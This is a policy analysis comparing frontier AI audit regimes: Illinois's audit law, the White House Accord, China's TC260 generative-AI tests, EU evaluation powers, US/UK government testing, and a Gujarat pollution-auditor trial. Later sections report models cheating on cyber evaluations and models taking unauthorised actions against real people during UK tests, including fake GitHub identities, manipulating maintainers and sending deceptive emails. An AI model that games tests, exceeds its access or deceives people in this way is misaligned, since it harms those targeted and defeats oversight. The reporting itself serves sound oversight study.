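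The enrolled text requires the developer to send a redacted copy of the audit report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, though Cooley's summary says only that the state receives "the audit report." If these officials request access to the report, they also receive a redacted version. The officials who enforce the law may therefore see no more of the audit than the public can read on the company's website. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain some of them in other ways, perhaps during a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so it should still be available if a court asks for it.

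Only the Attorney General can sue over violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers risk a penalty if they skip the audit, fail to publish the report, make misleading statements about their compliance, or break their own safety framework. Receiving a critical report is not in itself a violation, and the developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. However, a report that describes a broken commitment can help the Attorney General build a case. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators".

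The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at the second of their four AI Assurance Levels to cost at least that much, so a first fine might be no more expensive than a thorough audit. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, although bad publicity and the higher penalty for later violations make skipping the audit a poor strategy.

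### What a clean report would establish

Under Illinois's new requirement, an auditor checks whether a company complied with Section 10 of the Act, which mainly requires the company to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor does not certify that any model is safe, so Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* overstates the requirement by calling it "safety audits of frontier AI models".

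Suppose a developer's framework addresses biological weapons by committing the company to test every new model on a set of laboratory questions, send the result to a risk committee before release, and add a special filter to any model that scores above 60 percent. The auditor looks for the test results, the committee's minutes and the filter. If a model scored 64 percent and the company released it without the filter, that is probably a material deviation and belongs in the report. The company would have complied if it had released the model without the filter after a score of 58 percent.

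The auditor in this example doesn't have to decide whether 60 percent is a sensible limit, or whether the questions measure anything useful to someone building a weapon. Section 10 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally, but it doesn't set the thresholds. A company can raise its limit to 70 percent, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

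The Act also does not define "substantially" or "material". A developer that missed the committee meeting for one release out of 40 might still have substantially complied, but perhaps not if that release was its most dangerous model. The auditor has to decide, and two competent auditors could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

The frameworks also cover only catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a chatbot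 that encourages thousands of people to harm themselves in separate incidents.

Under the enrolled text, the audit covers only compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, although Skadden and Cooley both describe it as covering the whole Act. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, and the protections for whistleblowers are in Section 20. An auditor could therefore issue a clean report on a company that had reported an incident a month late. The auditor would still check whether staff followed the company's procedure for identifying and responding to such incidents, because the framework must describe that procedure. Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit covers the company's public claims about that risk.

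### The case for a compliance audit, and the case against

A company's safety framework is of little use to outsiders if they can't tell whether the company follows it. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and New York will from January 2027, but neither state requires anyone outside the company to check whether staff follow it. Illinois requires an audit that does this. The auditor can check whether a company kept to its own thresholds without deciding whether those thresholds are right, so the audit doesn't require agreement on how to measure a model's safety. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats this as a practical advantage because experts generally agree that safety benchmarks remain contested.

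The statute also sets the scope of the audit, so the developer can't negotiate it down. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the question of whether the company's safeguards had worked. Under the Illinois law, a developer could not prevent the auditor from asking whether it had applied the safeguards it promised in its framework, including those for models used only inside the company. The auditor's assessment of internal controls can also show problems other than broken promises, such as that the person responsible for safety has no power to delay a launch. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill, argued more broadly in a statement on the Illinois Senate Democrats' website that the state should put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs.

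The main weakness of the design is that the developer writes most of the criteria. The NYU Stern Center, which supports the law, observes that several laboratories publish frameworks too vague to audit, and quotes the commitment "we may also solicit external expert input…". An auditor can never find that a company broke this promise, because "may" allows the company to solicit no input. An auditor could find a breach of a more specific promise, such as having two named institutes test every model before release.

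Mandatory audits may even make the problem worse. Only a precise commitment exposes the developer to a critical report and a fine, so a cautious company lawyer would have a reason to make the framework vaguer before 2028. However, developers must publish a justification for every change, and journalists and customers can compare companies' frameworks, which puts pressure on developers to keep them precise. No one can know yet which effect will be stronger, since no developer has gone through an Illinois audit. The NYU Stern Center proposes that other states set substantive standards for an adequate framework. That would make the audits more informative, but legislators would then face the disagreement about safety benchmarks that the Illinois design avoids.

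A clean report may also reassure people more than it should, because readers who see that a company has passed an independent audit under a safety law will tend to assume that someone checked the product. Even the summary by Morrison Foerster's lawyers blurs the distinction between passing such an audit and having the product checked.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Their support shows that two leading developers considered the requirement workable, but it is weak evidence that the audit will be demanding. Companies that already publish frameworks and let in outside evaluators would find it easier to comply than rivals that do neither.

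### How the clause reached Illinois

The Illinois clause has a predecessor in California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with a section that required paperwork and also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. To assess compliance with that ban, an auditor would almost certainly have had to examine how the developer had judged the risk. The bill would also have required a state agency to write binding rules for the audits.

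Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost without enough regard for how people use them. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents but does not require an audit.

According to the NYU Stern Center, New York initially passed its RAISE Act with an audit requirement similar to the one in Illinois, then removed the requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires no independent audit.

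Illinois revived the auditor requirement that California had dropped and New York had negotiated away, but in a milder form than in California's SB 1047. SB 1047 would have had the auditor test the developer's conduct against a legal limit on risk, whereas the Illinois law has the auditor test it largely against the developer's own promises. This change probably made the clause easier to pass, and it is why the quality of the frameworks now matters so much.

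### The objection that no standards exist

Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the Illinois bill. According to the NYU Stern Center, they argued that an audit mandate was premature because there were no certified auditors, established auditing methods or authoritative safety standards. If they are right, the "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" that the Act refers to do not yet exist for frontier AI.

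The NYU Stern Center calls the objection weak for two reasons. First, developers, regulators and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and a legal deadline will encourage people to train as auditors and develop the missing methods. Second, the audit is limited in scope. The auditor checks whether a company follows its published framework and does not have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

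The point about modesty deals well with the lack of safety standards, because an auditor doesn't need an industry-wide definition of a safe model to find out whether a committee met before a release. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a worry that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. This is a serious problem for anyone testing what a model can do, but it matters less for an auditor who is checking committee minutes. The point about modesty fails, however, when a developer promises a result in its framework, such as safeguards that are "effective" against misuse, because the auditor then has to evaluate the safeguards with whatever methods exist.

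The Act also does not address the lack of auditing methods. Even a simple compliance audit needs rules on how many decisions to sample, how much to trust a document the company wrote about itself, and when a deviation becomes material. Without shared rules, readers can't easily tell how much work went into a clean report. The AI Assurance Levels are meant to solve this problem, but the Act specifies no minimum level, although the description of methods in each report should help a careful reader.

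Having time to develop audit standards helps only if someone writes them, and the Act gives nobody that job. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the Illinois emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. AI companies might also write the standards themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could produce detailed methods quickly because its members know the technology, but those members would also be shaping the standards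 by which others judge them.

If neither the agency nor the industry produces standards by 2028, "best practices" will probably mean whatever the first few evaluators did in their pilots. The trade groups are therefore right that early audits will be uneven. That doesn't mean Illinois should have waited, because developers have had little reason to pay for common auditing methods while no law required an audit.

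### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen promises from developers over a legal mandate. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the policy behind the accord as self-regulation.

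*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board will receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that problems are fixed.

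As written, the Accord gives the external auditor a more ambitious task than Illinois does, because the auditor has to assess whether the developer's controls are working. If a developer followed its monitoring procedure perfectly but the monitor missed most of the intrusions the developer's agents attempted, an Illinois auditor could still report that the developer complied with its framework. An auditor under the Accord should report that the controls are not working.

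The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, so it can't ensure that anyone does this work. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signatories and the administration read that differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. For now, the Accord doesn't excuse anyone from the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts compliance with federal rules as a substitute only if those rules require comparable audits.

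Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the promise of independent assessment and asks who audits the auditors. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still fair, and it applies to Illinois, where nobody accredits the auditors either.

Companies have begun to set their own criteria for evaluators. In October, Anthropic linked its work with METR to the Accord and named two more evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which resembles the Illinois ban on financial interests, but Anthropic can change its criteria at any time.

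The Accord originally had no deadlines. The six companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce how it plans to put its technical controls in place by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

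The order of these dates is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. That could be useful if the auditor comments on the drafts, but auditors who help write a standard are less independent when they judge compliance with it. "Monitoring" is also a looser task than an audit, which ends in a reported conclusion.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted on 6 December that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. A company that signed the Accord could meet every deadline announced so far and still have no finished audit at the end of 2027. SB 315 doesn't set a completion date either, but the Illinois Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have the audit done.

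## Tests, filings and inspections by governments

Under the Illinois law and the White House Accord, the company hires its own auditor, but some governments do the checking themselves. China makes companies test their services against official criteria and file the results, and the European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it. American and British officials test models before release, but mostly by agreement with the developer.

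### China's algorithm registry

China's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms created the algorithm registry. It covers algorithms with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which in practice means those that can influence what large numbers of people read, believe or do. The standard example is the algorithm that orders a news feed. According to Sheehan, developers must submit a security self-assessment and information on how they trained and deployed the algorithm, including which datasets they used. The regulator publishes a limited version of each filing it accepts.

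The 2021 rules give a company ten working days after launch to file, and the regulator 30 working days to accept the filing or reject it as incomplete. An algorithm can therefore run for weeks before an official reads about it. A company that registers with false information can lose its registration and, in serious cases, be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The fine is small for a large platform, but the regulator can also order the platform to stop updating its content, which would hurt a news app within hours.

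The registry gives officials a description of an algorithm and the company's own view of its risks. It doesn't show whether the description is accurate, and the 2021 rules set no pass mark for the algorithm itself.

### The tests for generative AI

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for chatbots, image generators and similar services that are open to the public and could influence opinion. For the filing, the company has to test what the service produces.

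TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out the tests in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually known as TC260-003. A national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. It is based on TC260-003 and keeps nearly all its figures, though its preface doesn't list the older document as replaced. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so its practical force comes from regulators using it when they decide on filings.

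| Test | TC260-003 (February 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on content safety | Bank of at least 2,000, updated monthly | Same |
| Sample and pass mark | At least 1,000 questions checked by people, 1,000 by keywords and 1,000 by classification models; at least 90% acceptable answers each time | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software; at least 90% each time |
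| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of at least 500; sample of at least 300; at least 95% refused | Same |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of at least 500; sample of at least 300; at most 5% refused | Same |
| Training data | At least 4,000 items checked by people, 96% acceptable; at least 10% of all data checked by software, 98% acceptable | Same, but separately for text, images, audio and video |

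A company first writes the 2,000 questions, which must cover 31 listed risks and every language and type of content that the service offers. It then draws 1,000 at random and has people read the model's answers. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The other two question banks test whether the model refuses the right questions. With a sample of 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. A model that refused every sensitive question would exceed the second limit.

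The two documents differ in how binding they make these numbers. In TC260-003, the 90 percent pass mark and both refusal rates are mandatory, while the figure of 2,000 questions is only recommended, so missing it can't affect the overall result. In the 2025 standard, the 90 percent pass mark is still in the main text, but the refusal rates and the sizes of the banks and samples are in an annex of test methods "for reference".

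The pass mark is fairly lenient. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, whereas the 1,000 clean trials in the earlier example put an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the failure rate. The comparison is a little unfair because a good test bank contains harder questions than people usually ask. A bigger weakness is that the pass mark applies to all 31 risks together. A bank of 2,000 questions can include as few as 50 on a political or discrimination risk, so a model could answer all 50 unacceptably and still score about 97.5 percent.

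The company may run the tests itself or hire a third party. Under TC260's rules, the assessment report gives a separate result for each provision, with supporting evidence, and the company submits the report with its filing. If the company does the assessment in-house, at least three people sign the report: the legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person who checked its legality. One person can sign in two capacities. The signatures make it harder for managers to blame an engineer later, but the company still writes the test questions and grades the answers itself.

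Officials can check those marks, since both documents are also meant as references for regulators. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials of the internet regulator were testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about politics. The Chinese system therefore involves more than self-assessment, although the regulator doesn't publish its own questions or the results.

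A company that fails a test can explain how another measure achieves the same effect as the missed requirement, or describe its plan for meeting the requirement later. Its overall result is then "partially met", and TC260-003 leaves the regulator to decide what to do with the filing. A company that offers a covered service without the assessment and filing breaks the 2023 rules, and the authorities can order it to suspend the service. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, but the lists do not show by how much each service passed.

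### Political control and the testing method

The first eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism or violence. Nine more concern discrimination. The other 14 cover business violations (such as copyright infringement), harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

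Political control also affects how many test questions each risk gets. The minimums for the separate risks add up to 1,130 questions, including 400 on the "socialist core values", 450 on discrimination and only 20 on endangering somebody's physical or mental health. The bank of questions that the model should answer has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot can't avoid these subjects and has to discuss them in an acceptable way.

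A democracy could use the same procedure with a different list. A regulator checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, could also require a minimum number of questions, a random sample, a pass mark and a limit on needless refusals. Sheehan similarly argues that countries can use the tools in Chinese AI rules in general for purposes ranging from controlling speech to democratic oversight of automated decisions. The test for needless refusals seems especially worth copying, because a model could pass a test that counts only harmful answers by refusing every question.

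The procedure suits some risks much better than others. A person can read an answer and judge whether it insults an ethnic group, but it is much harder to tell from single answers whether a model can break into a network over several days or behaves differently when it detects a test. TC260-003 asks companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself, or be used to write malware or make biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these risks. Neither document lists any of them separately among its 31 risks.

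It is also uncertain how strictly companies follow the standard. The translators who put the State Administration for Market Regulation's text into English at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt whether the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

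The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission investigate general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, when it has a reason to. The EU does not require providers to submit a filing that meets a pass mark before release. Providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes clear that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation that the Commission's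 AI Office can request.

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a model, either to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and can demand access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

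Suppose a provider states in its documents that its model can't help an amateur make a pathogen more dangerous, and the scientific panel has evidence that it can. The AI Office could ask for the provider's test results, find them insufficient, and have a biologist test a version of the model. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. A large provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, the same maximum as for breaking the marking duty.

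An Illinois auditor can't order anything, and the Illinois Attorney General would have to go to court for a much smaller fine than the Commission can impose. However, the usefulness of the European power depends on the Commission's decisions about when to use it. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to announce an evaluation or publish the findings, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and source code. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell whether the Commission is using the power at all.

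Routine outside testing comes from a voluntary document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It is separate from the 2026 code on marking AI-generated content. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model. They also promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves, and to give outside evaluators free access after release to the most capable version, including one with the fewest safeguards.

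A company can skip the promised outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. That exception is reasonable in a field with few evaluators, but a company that defines "qualified" narrowly could rely on it too often. The company has to justify the omission in its report, so the AI Office can check for this.

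The code also doesn't bind every company. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign are still subject to the Act, including Article 92.

### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

American and British government testers see many models earlier than the Commission is likely to, but they depend on the developers' consent. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that build on earlier partnerships and allow CAISI to test models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

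Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. NIST describes the results as a way to encourage "voluntary product improvements" and names no score that would stop a release.

The British equivalent is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Developers give it access to leading models before release, but it isn't a regulator and can't order a company to delay a launch. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute works with companies to strengthen their safeguards in response to its findings. In the institute's early days, techUK (2024), the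 British technology industry's trade association, wrote that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, publish selected results, and not declare any model "safe" or "unsafe".

The AI Security Institute nevertheless publishes a lot. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart released joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, conducted before the models' release. In July 2026, the two published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. In September, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks targeted the software supply chain, the shared components that other programs depend on.

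Its publications also show how difficult the testing has become. The institute found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score doesn't necessarily show real capability. Results also depend on how much computing power the tester lets the model use. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A ministry that cuts the testing budget may therefore underestimate the risks.

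Testing can itself cause harm. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cyber evaluations in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate the maintainers of real software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safety filters. It published an incident report, and in October it published an account of its new security measures and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Few private evaluators have had to explain a failure of their own in such detail. An audit law that requires realistic testing should probably also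 include rules for the tester's security.

### The June 2026 order and the 30-day window

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second American route for testing, run largely by security agencies. It directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

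The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government select these partners together. The public may have to wait longer for the model. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement.

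Officials finished the framework in early August and presented it to leading AI companies, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan pieced together some of its contents from news reports and people familiar with the process. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though one source said neither criterion was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies review a version as close to launch-ready as possible. Submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees may have limited access during the review.

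That last rule could limit the risks of internal use, but only during the review, and reviewing a launch-ready version is too late to address earlier failures. Thirty days is also short, roughly the bottom of the range for the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels. The order provides for access to the model, but not to the company's decision records or staff.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid a review, but some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry American officials most, although American testers can download those without permission.

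### Is it a licensing system?

On paper, the order expands voluntary oversight but stops short of formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Washington think tank CSIS saw little appetite in the administration for regulating the industry, but that analysis came before the events that changed many people's minds.

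On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The measure affected more than foreign users, because Anthropic had to withdraw both models from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI complied but did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Reports emerged on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

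The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single one does. After what happened to Anthropic, a company asked to delay a launch has good reason to agree to the delay. Conner (2026) also calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, but Conner wrote the Center's article too, so the two are not independent support. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to the policy as burdensome regulation, also called it a "de facto licensing regime" in remarks quoted by Nolan.

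The critics are right that in June the government stopped the distribution of one company's models and decided when another company could launch, but they can't show from two cases that every covered model now needs permission. The compulsion came from export controls, a separate legal power that existed before the voluntary framework, so repealing the framework would not remove that power.

In some respects the arrangement protects companies less than a formal licence would. A licensing statute would normally state who has to apply, the criteria, how long a decision can take and how to appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Developers that want to comply can't know the threshold in advance, and they have no obvious way to contest a result they disagree with.

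### Government testers and private auditors

Government testers don't always have stronger legal powers than private auditors. The Commission can demand access and the Chinese authorities can suspend a service, but the British institute has to ask for access. From 2028 an Illinois auditor will have a firmer legal right to a company's documents than the British institute has now. In the United States, CAISI tests by consent, while another part of its department can take a model off the market.

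Governments have an advantage where the relevant knowledge is secret. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know which details matter, and few private firms could lawfully hold that information. Public bodies can also employ strong technical teams, as Britain has shown. Their weakness is continuity. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days. A change of president is less likely to unseat the head of a private auditor.

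Some secrecy makes tests better, because it keeps developers from training models on the questions and attackers from copying methods for finding dangerous capabilities. Neither reason justifies keeping the rules secret, such as which models are covered, who may see them and what happens after a bad result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group quoted by Nolan, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. In Illinois, by contrast, anyone can read the law that sets the auditor's task.

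Private auditors may be too lenient with the companies that pay them. Government testers don't depend on those fees, but their superiors may want to help a friendly company or punish a critic. Political control is an open purpose of China's tests, while in the United States the risk comes from officials' discretion. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election. It also notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models. Neither point proves a political motive, and the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But without published criteria or reasons, outsiders can't tell a justified restriction from retaliation.

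The Center proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge of oversight instead of the national security services. A civilian agency could still ask the NSA to run a classified cyber test, but the agency would have to justify any restriction under public rules, which the NSA's present role in designating models doesn't require.

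## What earlier audit mandates show about independence and quality

People have long suspected that auditors are lenient with the companies that pay them. No frontier AI developer has yet gone through a mandatory audit, so the best evidence on this problem comes from laws that required audits of factories, hiring software and social media platforms.

### Why it matters who hires the auditor

A company pays for its audit, but regulators and the public rely on the report. Suppose two firms each offer to audit a developer for $1 million, and one is known for finding many faults. The developer can hire the other without offering a bribe or giving a reason, and both firms will notice who won the contract. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but that does not remove the pressure on auditors to find fewer faults.

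Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, argue that when audited parties hire their auditors directly, auditors have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. This arrangement also rewards careless work, since an auditor who already knows what the report will conclude can save money by not collecting the evidence. In every third-party audit market the researchers knew of at the time, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

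### A trial with factories in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to have an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits the plant three times, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules included several safeguards: the board certified auditors and could revoke their certification, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

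The plants still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed about half of all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions under new rules. These plants received a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing their own. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the pool tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees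 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants under the old rules, where the auditors didn't expect a check. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

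Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining the trial.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new rules, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The board's penalties explain this pattern, because honest reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of punishment. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where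 the excess was under half the limit.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. The estimate falls to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The trial's two years may also have been too short for auditors and checkers to start colluding.

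Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees across the state in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state had not introduced repeat checks on site by 2019. Nobody has shown that the reform works as well without these checks, and Duflo and colleagues thought the parts depended on each other. A plant can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if no one will repeat the measurement.

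### How much of this applies to AI

A frontier developer under the Illinois law chooses and pays its auditor, just as a Gujarati textile mill did, so the auditor has the same incentive. Under the old Gujarat system, auditors misreported on a large scale despite certification, a limit on consecutive years with the same client and the threat of being struck off. Those safeguards may help an AI audit regime, but they are unlikely to be enough while the developer picks the auditor and nobody repeats the work.

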